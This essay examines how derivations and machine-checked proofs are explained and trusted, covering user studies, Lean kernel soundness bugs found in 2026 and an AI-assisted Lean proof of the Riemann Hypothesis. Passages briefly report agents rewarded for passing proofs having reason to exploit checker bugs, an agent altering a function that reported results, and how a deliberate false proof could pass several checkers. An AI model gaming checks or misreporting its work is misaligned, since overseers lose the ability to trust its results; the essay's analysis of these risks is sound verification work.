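| Trace | How did the system conclude that Cy is authorised? | The derivation |
| Strategy | Why did it try Dan's delegation before Ben's? | The run log and a readable search strategy |
| Justification | Why can Ben pass on access that he received from Ana? | The company's reasons for adopting R2 |

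"Justification" here means the reason for a rule, whereas in a truth maintenance system it means a recorded step. An auditor can check whether the rules allowed the conclusion using only the trace, but a manager deciding whether to keep R2 needs the justification.

### Persuading readers and helping them find errors

*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) compared the three kinds of explanation in a laboratory experiment. Twenty practising financial auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated auditing expert system. Explanations made the conclusions more acceptable to them, and justifications changed their attitudes the most.

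The experiment measured whether the auditors' beliefs changed, not whether they became better at telling good advice from bad. Ye and Johnson expected the results to apply in other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to verify. There, a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could do a lot of harm, because readers have few other ways to discover the mistake.

More recent experiments have measured error detection directly, using explanations written by language models. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 online participants one explanation of the reasoning behind a model's moral judgement of a scene, which was presented in a picture and a short text. Some explanations were free of known errors. In others, the researchers had removed an important premise or step, inserted a contradiction, or invented a detail. Participants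 said whether the explanation contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Change to the explanation | Participants who reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

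About 60% of the participants who read an explanation with an omission noticed nothing wrong. Since 15.5% reported errors in the clean explanations, some of those who reported an error in the flawed ones may have been guessing. Trust and agreement with the verdict were strongly correlated (0.82), and people who agreed were somewhat less likely to report an error. Confident wording also made people less likely to report errors but hardly changed their agreement or trust, so a questionnaire about trust alone would have missed this effect.

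Park and colleagues chose moral questions as a difficult case because readers cannot look up the right answer and may already have strong opinions. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) used problems with definite answers in arithmetic, factual research and logic. Their 50 participants compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning, including a simple series of steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a division into smaller problems.

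To keep differences in accuracy from affecting the comparison, the study used only 27 problems that the model had answered correctly in all six formats. The researchers added one error to each of 42 explanations from nine of these problems and checked the changes by hand. Participants preferred the formats with plans or subproblems, but were better at detecting and locating errors in the simple series of steps. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms on correct explanations, and to high trust with little willingness to verify the answer. The explanations averaged fewer than four steps, so the results may not apply to long ones, where readers may need more structure.

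Neither experiment used formal derivations, but their results suggest how to divide the work between people and checkers. If step 3 of the delegation example omits the premise authorised(ben), a checker will always reject it, whereas a human reader may well miss the omission. But a checker cannot detect that the company forgot to exclude suspended employees when it wrote R2. That takes somebody who knows what the policy should achieve, and people may be poor at noticing it too. A list of exceptions to consider would probably help the reader more than a well-written explanation of R2.

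### Making a long derivation shorter

Even a clear derivation becomes hard to follow when it has hundreds of steps, like the proof about prime factorisation from *Generative Logic*. One solution is to prove an intermediate result, called a lemma, and cite it wherever it is needed. Suppose Ben delegates to 20 colleagues. Deriving each person's access separately takes 3 steps, or 60 in total. Proving authorised(ben) once as a lemma takes 2 steps, and each colleague then needs only 1 more, for a total of 22. But someone who reads only one colleague's final step will not see that all 20 depend on F2, Ana's delegation to Ben.

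Finding the shortest derivation can be difficult. *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments* shows that deciding whether a proof of at most a given size exists is NP-complete even when the record of possible inferences is fairly small, so no known method is fast in every case. The difficulty comes from reusing lemmas. A long derivation of a lemma may be worthwhile if several other parts of the proof can use it, so a program cannot simply choose the shortest derivation of each part. If the proof must instead repeat a lemma's steps at every use, each part can be shortened separately, and a method similar to finding the shortest route on a map works efficiently.

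The shortest proof may not be the easiest to understand. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) reports interviews with ten people who often worked with description logics, formal languages for defining concepts and the relationships between them. In one comparison, six found a condensed proof easier and only one preferred the detailed version. In another, seven preferred the individual steps of a proof from the reasoner ELK to those of a proof optimised for size. The participants disagreed about whether a long proof with simple steps is generally easier than a short one with complicated steps. The interviews recorded preferences, so they do not show which proofs people understood better.

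A system can also let the reader choose what to leave out. *Evonne* (Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that displays description logic proofs and can condense them for a reader who already knows certain terms. It omits the derivations of statements that use only those terms. In the proof of Cy's access, a reader familiar with Ana and Ben might see authorised(ben) as a starting point. This would save time unless the reader wanted to know what would happen if Ana withdrew F2, which the condensed proof would not show.

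Editors for description logics often show even less, listing only the stored statements responsible for a conclusion. For Cy's access, these would be F1, F2, F3, R1 and R2. The list is enough for someone who wants to know which statements to examine, but it doesn't show how the statements work together, which is why Alrabbaa and colleagues also display full proofs.

Other designers tried to measure which steps a reader could skip. The draft chapter *Explanation* (1980), apparently part of Davis's account of TEIRESIAS, has a section on the need for an "information metric". Davis measured the size of a step as −log CF, where CF is the rule's certainty factor. A step that is true by definition has a factor of 1 and so a size of 0, while less certain steps are larger. Certainty factors multiply along a chain of rules, so the sizes add up, and a user could ask WHY across a longer stretch of reasoning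 without reading every small step. But a rule with a factor of 1 may be wrong, and this measure makes it one of the first to be hidden from the user.

Wallis and Shortliffe's (1981) prototype used the complexity and importance of each piece of reasoning to tailor its explanations to the user. A specialist and a student could therefore receive different accounts of the same conclusion. This is useful for teaching, but two auditors who received different accounts might not realise that they had examined different evidence.

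Explanations of conclusions that depend on the absence of a fact are harder to shorten, because the reader may want to know why the fact is absent. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (2026) surveys ways of explaining answer-set programs, whose rules can include such conditions. One method draws a graph with separate arrows for statements that support a conclusion and statements that conflict with it. If authorised employees can open the file unless they are suspended, authorised(cy) would support Cy's permission and suspended(cy) would conflict with it. Another method finds a minimal set of assumptions and builds an explanation from them. This gives the reader less to study, but other sets of assumptions might support the same conclusion.

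A written summary such as "Cy has access through Ana and Ben" is shorter still, but nobody can replay it because it does not identify the rules or the facts. The person or program that wrote it may also have misread a correct derivation. Linking each sentence to the steps it summarises lets readers check it. The checker needs the full derivation whatever form the summary takes.

### Does anyone need to read a proof?

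Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that people believe proofs because other people have read them. Mathematicians rarely write out every formal step. They present an argument to colleagues, who look for mistakes, simplify it, connect it with other results and use it in their own work. They come to trust a theorem that survives this process, though most theorems attract little attention and some published proofs turn out to be wrong.

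De Millo, Lipton and Perlis concluded that proofs that computer programs are correct could not earn confidence in the way that mathematical theorems do. Such proofs are usually long and tedious, and each concerns one program, so colleagues have little reason to read them, discuss them or reuse their ideas. The three also pointed out that a real program's specification can be long and complicated and may keep changing, so even a correct proof may be of little use.

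The description of mathematics as a social process is persuasive, but it doesn't separate finding mistakes in a proof's steps from what else a proof can provide. A program can check the steps without anyone reading them all, and this is how the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples was checked. Readers are also less reliable at finding mistakes than the argument suggests, since generations of mathematicians studied Euclid's first proposition without adding the missing axiom to his system.

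A record can also help people understand a result, but checking it doesn't by itself give them that understanding. A checked but unread proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, could settle whether the conjecture is true without giving mathematicians the new ideas they hope to gain from a proof. Similarly, a checker can accept MYCIN's use of the tetracycline rule, but a student still has to learn elsewhere how the drug affects bones and teeth.

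Public discussion also tests whether definitions and rules mean what people think they mean. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's argument applies to formal systems here too, because a checker takes the knowledge base and the goal as given. In the delegation example, colleagues who would never read a long derivation may have a lot to say about who should be allowed to pass on access.

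## How far an accepted proof can be trusted

If a checker accepts a derivation of authorised(cy), anyone who relies on that result also relies on the checker and on several things it did not examine. Together, these make up the trusted base.

| Item | What could go wrong in the delegation example | How an auditor can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal statement | The goal says only that *someone* is authorised | Read the goal and every definition it uses |
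| Axioms | Somebody has entered authorised(cy) as a fact | List everything the derivation assumes without proof |
| Parser and display | Two employees both appear on the screen as "cy" | Read the displayed text back in and compare |
| Checker's code | The checker skips a comparison | Run a different checker, or prove this one sound |
| Compiler | The source code makes the comparison, but the compiled program doesn't | Use a checker written in another language |
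| Machine | A memory error turns "reject" into "accept" | Repeat the check on other computers |

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998), Robert Pollack imagined someone announcing a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. He asked how a proof too long to read could give anyone else a reason to believe the theorem. He answered that a simple checker can establish whether the file contains a derivation in a given formal system, but a person has to judge whether the last line means Fermat's Last Theorem. He accepted that one difference from ordinary mathematics would remain, because trusting the checker also requires knowledge about the physical world, such as whether the computer works.

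### Proving the wrong theorem

Suppose someone translates "Is Cy authorised?" into the looser goal that authorised(w) holds for some w. F1 and R1 establish this for Ana in one step. The derivation passes the step check and the premise check, and it passes the goal test because its conclusion matches the formal goal. The system would still report success if Ana had withdrawn all her delegations.

A goal that is too strong is less dangerous than one that is too weak. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such claims, gives a short formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement, but nobody can prove it unless the system is unsound. The mistake is likely to be noticed when every attempt at a proof fails, whereas a goal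 that is too weak is easy to prove.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it does.

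Even a short statement can rest on many definitions. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most difficult ones carefully.

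According to Xena, the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This argument is reasonable for mistakes that would make the statement false, such as leaving a group out of the list. But a proof doesn't rule out mistakes that make the statement weaker, like the loosened goal about Cy.

### What the proof assumes

An axiom is a proposition that the system accepts without proof. Lean proofs normally use at most three axioms. The first treats propositions that imply each other as equal, the second lets a proof choose an element from any nonempty collection, and the third makes related elements equal when a proof groups them together. Anyone who writes a Lean file can add more axioms, and a careless or dishonest author could add the theorem itself as one.

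An axiom audit lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. It also exposes unfinished proofs, because Lean treats "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof, as an axiom. The premise check in the delegation example serves the same purpose.

An audit of this kind will not reveal an assumption that is part of the theorem. The proposition "if Dan owns the file, Cy is authorised" follows from R1, R2 and F5 without any new fact. Someone who overlooks the condition will think the system has proved that Cy is authorised, so the auditor has to read the theorem itself as well as the list of axioms.

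### What the screen shows

Suppose the company has two employees called Cy, with the internal names cy and cy2, and the system displays both as "cy". If Ana delegates to the second one, the system correctly derives authorised(cy2), but the screen shows authorised(cy). The checker has made no mistake, but the reader believes that the first Cy is authorised, which nobody has proved.

Freek Wiedijk named this kind of problem in *Pollack-Inconsistency* (2012). He wanted systems to have a property closely related to being able to correctly read the formulas they print. The company's system can't do this, because typing in the displayed text gives a proposition about the first Cy. Wiedijk showed that many proof assistants had this fault and that a small change to the printing code could fix it. The company's system could read its output back in before displaying it, and show the internal name whenever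 the result differs from the original. An auditor can also avoid relying on the display by using a program to compare the internal forms of the theorem and the goal.

### Soundness bugs

A soundness bug lets a checker accept a false proposition. In most logics, everything follows from a contradiction, so a checker that accepts one contradiction can be made to accept any proposition, including authorised(dan).

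In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported that people had found an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, now called Rocq. They explained that efficient checking needs complex code, and that much of Coq's code relied on unwritten assumptions that a later change could easily break. *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* (2015), by Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu, described a history of inconsistencies in Isabelle from combining certain kinds of definition, and proved that the combinations are safe under stated conditions.

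Breitner (2026), one of Lean's developers, writes in *Riemann con leche* that Lean had very few soundness bugs for many years. That changed in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Early that year, people used AI to find soundness bugs in Rocq, and in July and August Lean's developers fixed several in Lean (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026; *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026; *Lean 4.33.1*, 2026). The release notes compare Lean's kernel with two other kernels, lean4lean and nanoda, which is written in Rust.

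| Fixed in | Where the fault was | Would another check have caught a false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | Kernel, if hostile code ran in the same process | Yes, the recommended procedure for suspicious proofs was not affected |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | Kernel | Yes, but only with an up-to-date version of nanoda |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Kernel | Not nanoda, which also accepted the false proof, but probably lean4lean |
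| 4.33.1, 21 August | Kernel (a separate fault) | Yes, nanoda rejected both known false proofs |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Memory management beneath the kernel | Yes, kernels that don't run on Lean's own software were not affected |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Older versions of an arithmetic library that the kernel uses | Yes, kernels that don't use the library |

Patrick Hulin found the first fault with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's internal models produced false proofs for both August kernel faults. The last two rows show that reading the kernel's code isn't enough, because the kernel also depends on the software beneath it.

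None of this shows that anyone has used these faults to pass off a false theorem as true. Breitner says he hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. But developers now reward agents for producing proofs that pass, which gives agents a reason to look for such bugs.

### Testing the case for independent checkers

The usual argument for running several checkers is that they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Most rows of the table support this, but the first August kernel fault doesn't, because nanoda accepted the same false proof. This may be because people who write a second kernel tend to follow the design of the first.

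The fault that Lean's developers fixed on 28 July is a different kind of counterexample. Nanoda did not have that fault, but an older version had an unrelated one. Ramana Kumar, who had discovered the fault in Lean, showed that a single false proof could exploit both faults. The two kernels had different faults, as the argument would lead one to expect, but they still accepted the same false result.

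Running two checkers protects much better against accidental errors than against someone trying to get a false proof accepted. If each checker wrongly accepts one faulty proof in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, an accidental error will get past both only once in a million times. An attacker needs one usable fault in each checker and a proof that exploits all of them. If each checker independently has a 30% chance of containing a fault the attacker can find, the chance that all of them do is 9% for two checkers and 2.7% for three.

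Agreement between two kernels is therefore strong evidence that an honestly written proof is correct. If the author may have searched for weaknesses in the checkers, or trained a model that did, the auditor should use the latest version of each checker and would also want protection against faults that nobody has found yet.

### Simpler kernels and verified checkers

One way to reduce faults is to give the kernel less to do. In *Formalising Mathematics in Simple Type Theory* (2018), Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, argued that a simple logic dating from 1940 is enough for serious mathematics. HOL Light, which has a very small kernel, uses such a logic. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, chose a richer logic. It makes some mathematics easier to express, but the kernel has to process definitions of new kinds of data and decide when two expressions count as the same. Several of the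 2026 faults were in this extra work.

The two systems also treat finished proofs differently. Paulson favours Milner's design, which discards them, while Lean can export a complete proof as a file that other people's checkers can read. After the 28 July fix, the nonprofit that develops Lean, co-founded by de Moura, promised more testing and more independent kernels. An extra kernel needs a saved proof to check, so the 2026 bugs strengthen the case for keeping proofs, at least when outsiders have to check the result.

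A verified checker comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. This covers undiscovered faults in its code and any flaw in the logic that a false proof could exploit. Mario Carneiro has been working for years on such a proof for lean4lean, but the theory was unfinished in the summer of 2026, so Breitner looked for a faster approach. He first modified nanoda to justify each of its steps in set theory. For example, if it replaced one expression with another, it had to prove that both stood for the same set. This worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. He later created con-leche, a formally verified checker that he had just finished when the Lean community needed it in November.

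A verified checker has a trusted base too. Its soundness proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and some other program had to check that proof. Con-leche is also built with Lean's own compiler. An auditor who doubts the compiler can run nanoda as well, since it is written in Rust.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis became a real example of a proof that had been checked but not read. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function (a number where the function equals 0) has real part ½, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function is closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed.

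On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He published it as a Lean library rather than a mathematical paper. The library has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that the theorem was stated correctly in Lean and that the proof was correct. The statement uses four criteria that Xena had published eight days before the release.

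**The formal statement is right.** The theorem uses Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis, which is that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is ½. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. It uses n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described this formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the release, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit this proof. Their project also used the theory behind it to prove a classical theorem about primes, which would have been difficult if the definitions were badly wrong.

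**The library compiles.** Compiling code of this size is difficult. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The author declined to make any claims until the code had compiled, which it did on a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory that Anthropic provided. For the Riemann Hypothesis, community members supplied computers, and dozens of people reported that the library had compiled and produced the same exported proof.

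**The code proves that statement.** Community members wrote a separate file that contains the statement without a proof and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and con-leche's comparison mode, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly, so nobody had to rely on how the theorem looked on screen or search 17 million lines for a quietly changed definition.

**The proof is valid.** Lean source files can contain programs that run during compilation, and a hostile one could interfere with the kernel, so the community ran the checkers on an export that contains only data. According to the joint statement, Lean's official kernel, the verified checkers con-leche and con-ron, and several independent checkers in different languages examined the export.

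### Sutherland's log

Most of the technical detail comes from a log by a mathematician at MIT, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. These are the main results as of 22:05 UTC on the day of the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile every module (file) | All 175,187 passed |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | All 8,322 identical, byte for byte |
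| Audit the axioms of the five main theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Match the five theorems with the separate statements, using con-leche | All five match |
| Replay every module through Lean's kernel | All passed |
| Run nanoda on the full export | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| Run con-leche on the full export | Accepted in just over 3 minutes |
| Run lean4lean on every module | All passed, five of them after a rerun with a higher limit on steps |
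| Run Lean's kernel on the full export | Still running |
| Run comparator from start to finish | Still running, with the statements and axioms already checked |

The library uses Lean 4.33.1, the version with the August repairs. Older copies of con-leche and con-ron neither accepted nor rejected the proof because they didn't support one kind of data definition in it. The newer con-leche accepted the proof.

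According to the news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), the last two checks in the table were still unfinished on 22 November. The previous day's joint statement had already listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. Someone else may have finished that run before Sutherland, but the statement doesn't specify who ran which checker. This matters little because Lean's kernel had already accepted every module separately and two other kernels had accepted the whole export.

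Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming agent from the company whose model had helped to find the proof. Readers can check the results themselves because he published the exported proof, with hashes of the files and the commands for checking it. Anyone with about 50 GB of memory and a 64-thread processor can repeat the con-leche check in under four minutes. Relying only on the agent's report would be a serious weakness, since an agent in Philipp's study altered a function that reported results.

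The evidence about the statement is somewhat weaker for the other four theorems, which include a version of the hypothesis for a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, explains that Alpöge's library defines these four propositions itself. The tools confirmed that the proofs match the separate copies of these propositions, but the propositions were not in Mathlib for experts to examine before the release. The joint statement explicitly certifies only the Riemann Hypothesis.

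### A shorter version

On 26 November, ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reported that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines of code. They also released a more readable version of about 300,000 lines with documentation. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, while the short version takes one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer if Mathlib is already compiled. Lean's kernel, comparator, nanoda, con-leche and con-ron all accepted it.

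The rewrite makes it much easier for an outsider to repeat the check. Its acceptance also makes it less likely that the original passed because of an unknown kernel fault. Restructuring the code and replacing parts of the argument would probably have removed any accidental dependence on such a fault, and the checkers would then have rejected the new version. This evidence is not fully independent, because the same company's model wrote both versions.

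Outsiders had managed much less. A community project called rh-trim used automated tools to remove code the final theorems did not need, but it cut only about 8%, and the reduced version never compiled. The project also found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest develops what that argument needs, including established mathematical theories that Mathlib did not yet contain.

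### Correct before anyone understood it

By 21 November, the Riemann Hypothesis, as Mathlib states it, was known to follow from Lean's three standard axioms, unless several separately written checkers had all failed on the same proof. No mathematician had needed to follow the argument. Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that even Alpöge said he was releasing the proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. It also quotes Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, who said the computer is "way pickier than I am". He expected a proof that satisfied the computer would very probably satisfy him too, but he did not yet understand this one.

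Only one of Alpöge's original files contained any comments. When the short version appeared, no mathematician had read all of it and there was no accompanying paper. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reported that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had written a draft explaining the methods. In early December, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying that no human fully understood the proof yet.

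The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to the problem, but its rules require more than a correct proof. According to unwire.hk, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. On 22 November, the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, pointed out that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

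The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the announcement of a formally verified proof a moment of "enormous historic significance". It does not dispute the result or announce a decision about the prize. The institute says the principles behind its rules still hold, and that they concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. It expects that reaching a rigorous human understanding of the proof will be arduous.

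## Language models inside a separated architecture

A language model can do almost any job in a separated system. Its job and how its output is accepted or rejected determine what an auditor can still check. When a neural network only chooses the next clause for a theorem prover, its mistakes cannot make the prover accept a false conclusion, but most other jobs carry more risk.

| Job given to the model | What accepts or rejects its work | What an auditor can check | What remains uncertain |
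|---|---|---|---|
| Translate sentences into formulas | Often nothing, before a solver reasons from them | Every step of the reasoning | Whether the formulas mean what the sentences mean |
| Search for a proof | A kernel | The proof and its premises | Whether the formal statement is the right one |
| Apply the rules | Often nothing outside the model | Which premises each step had available | Whether each conclusion follows |
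| Check informal steps | Nothing, since the model is the judge | Each step and the reason given for it | Whether the judge was right |

### Translating sentences into formulas

The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) defines autoformalization as automatically generating formal statements that capture the meaning of sentences in natural language. *Logic-LM* (2023) is an early example that uses a language model. The model translates a problem and its question into a symbolic language, and a deterministic solver works out the answer. A set of rules or another model then translates the answer back into ordinary language. In *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (2026), Guo, Li and colleagues report that Logic-LM improved on standard prompting by 39.2% on tests of logical reasoning.

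LINC, a system from the same year, sent its translations to the theorem prover Prover9 and took a majority vote over several attempts. Voting removes occasional mistakes but not those the model makes almost every time.

In *PROOF OF THOUGHT* (Ganguly, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024), the language model writes a structured file with separate sections for facts, rules and the propositions to verify. An interpreter converts the file into first-order logic for the solver Z3. Every item has a type, such as Person or Equipment, so the system can reject a request for a forklift's skill level before any reasoning starts. Two of the paper's example rules state that every worker wears some equipment and that anyone wearing safety gear is safe. An auditor who reads these rules can see that they don't prove every worker is safe, because the equipment might not be safety gear.

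The guarantee in these systems is conditional. If the formulas are right, the solver's answer follows from them. Suppose a company's policy is "Only employees may open the file", and a model has to translate it:

| Translation | Formula | What follows if Dan is an employee |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | may_open(x) gives employee(x) | Nothing about whether Dan may open the file |
| Wrong | employee(x) gives may_open(x) | Dan may open the file |

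With the wrong formula, the solver derives may_open(dan) in one valid step. The derivation passes the step check, the premise check and the goal test, because none of them compares the formulas with the policy. The log is also complete, but it records a solution to the wrong problem. An auditor can find the mistake only by comparing the formula with the policy, so the system has to store the original sentence beside each formula.

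### How often translations are faithful

Some bad translations do no harm because the solver cannot run them. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) therefore reports both the share of translations that run and the share of those that lead to the right answer. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) describes mistakes that the solver may fail to detect. A model may drop a "for all", invent a premise, or write "like" in one formula and "likes" in another, which the solver treats as two unrelated predicates.

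In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) tested translations by three small models from different developers. On three standard test sets, between 66% and 74% of the translations matched the reference formulas. On their own set of longer, deliberately difficult sentences, 1,288 of 3,000 translations were malformed and only 692 (23.1%) matched. Larger models would probably do better, but Clark and Katz chose small ones because they mainly wanted to compare ways of checking translations.

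Using a language model to check the translations worked badly. On the difficult set, the judges based on Mistral and Phi accepted more than 96% of the correct translations but rejected only 4.8% and 10.5% of the incorrect ones, so their approval was very weak evidence that a translation was correct.

FOL-Proof instead checks a translation against readings that it derives without a language model. It works in three steps:

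1. A hand-built grammar of English produces the possible readings of the sentence. "Every student read a book", for example, can mean that they all read the same book or that each read a possibly different one.
2. A fixed set of rules turns each reading into a formula.
3. Z3 tests whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to any of them.

If a reading matches the translation, FOL-Proof certifies the translation and records the reading, the rules and the result so that others can recheck them. It rejects a translation only after trying every reading it can handle. If it can neither certify nor reject the translation, it abstains.

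Clark and Katz then answered only the problems in which every premise and the question had a certified translation. They compared this with using the first translation that ran.

| Test set | First translation that ran: all questions answered correctly | Accuracy when it answered | Certified only: all questions answered correctly | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 76.5% | 85.2% | 25.5% | 100% |
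| RuleTaker | 85.3% | 88.4% | 70.2% | 100% |
| PrOntoQA | 51.1% | 98.6% | 56.7% | 100% |

Certification removed all the wrong answers, but on ProofWriter it also removed two-thirds of the right ones, because one uncertified premise blocks a whole problem.

The perfect accuracy also depends on the test material. For each kind of test set, Clark and Katz used a language model to help write a profile of its conventions, such as whether "the cat" refers to one animal or to a class of animals. A company's policy documents have no such conventions, so the results may not apply to them.

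FOL-Proof can also certify a reading that nobody intended. It accepted "no A is P" as a translation of "Some A is not P", because the grammar allows the "not" to apply to the whole sentence. English speakers would rarely understand the sentence that way.

In the repair experiment, Clark and Katz gave the model up to three more attempts at each of 500 rejected translations. Asking it to try again fixed 4.8%, giving it a short diagnosis of the error fixed 22.8%, and showing it the acceptable formulas fixed 62.6%. But once the model had seen the acceptable formulas, it could copy one, so a match would no longer show that two independent methods had reached the same formula.

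Measurements of faithfulness contain errors because people make mistakes in the reference formulas. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports syntactic errors in 10.5% of the formulas in one collection and 3% in another. In 9.1% of cases in the first collection and 7% in the second, its two reviewers disagreed about whether the original formula was correct.

Another difficulty is that real documents leave much unsaid. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) studied non-disclosure agreements. One clause allows the recipient to use confidential information solely for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. To conclude that this rules out any purpose not stated in the agreement, a reader must assume that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

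When Wang and colleagues relabelled such examples under strict logic, they changed 109 labels. In 89 of these, the earlier annotators had marked a conclusion as following from the clause or contradicting it, when it did neither. Annotators with training in formal reasoning agreed on only 81% of labels. A translator therefore has to decide which unstated assumptions to add. A lawyer may reasonably dispute the choice, but can at least find each assumption if the model writes it as a formula.

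### Searching for proofs

When a model searches for a proof, it can be wrong most of the time without doing any damage, as long as a kernel decides what to accept. Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh (2026), in *ProofSketcher*, divide the work as follows:

| Step | Part that does it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Find lemmas that might help | Library search | No |
| Write a sketch that names the method for each step, such as induction or splitting into cases | Language model | No |
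| Turn each step of the sketch into exact propositions to prove | Kernel | Yes |
| Prove the simpler propositions | Kernel | Yes |
| Translate harder propositions for an outside solver | Translation layer | Yes |
| Prove the harder propositions and return certificates | Outside solver | No |
| Check the certificates | Certificate checker | Yes |
| Store accepted proofs for replay | Proof store | Yes |
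| Rewrite a step that failed | Language model | No |

Suppose the goal is to show that, for any whole number n, either n or n + 1 is even. The model might sketch a proof that splits on whether n is even. The kernel then produces two propositions to prove, one assuming n is even and the other assuming it isn't. The first is immediate. In the second, n = 2k + 1 for some k, so n + 1 = 2(k + 1), which a solver can prove and certify.

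The model supplies only the condition for the split, so it cannot leave out a case. If the proof of the second case fails, the kernel reports the failed step and the kind of failure, such as a missing lemma. The model then rewrites that step, and the system keeps the proof of the first case.

The translation layer is easy to overlook. The paper's design section lists only the kernel, certificate checker and proof store as trusted, but its discussion adds the layer that translates propositions into the solver's format. If that layer changed "n + 1 is even" to "n + 1 is a whole number", the solver could return a valid certificate for a proposition that doesn't help the proof. Similarly, the solver Sundance refuted a different problem from the one in its input file.

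Kommuru and colleagues count a problem as solved only if the kernel accepts a proof that it can replay. Their system, ProofSketcher, solved 92.21% of miniF2F, a set of competition-style problems, compared with 88.93% for the language model DeepSeek-Prover-V2. On ProofNet, which pairs informal statements with Lean versions, ProofSketcher solved 44.62% and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 37.10%. On theorems from the Mathlib library, ProofSketcher solved 58.25%, compared with 51.20% for the older system ReProver.

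These results are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't name the language model or state how many attempts each system had. A stronger model could explain the whole gain. The kernel works in first-order logic with simple arithmetic, while the test problems use Lean's richer logic, and the paper doesn't explain how it converts between the two.

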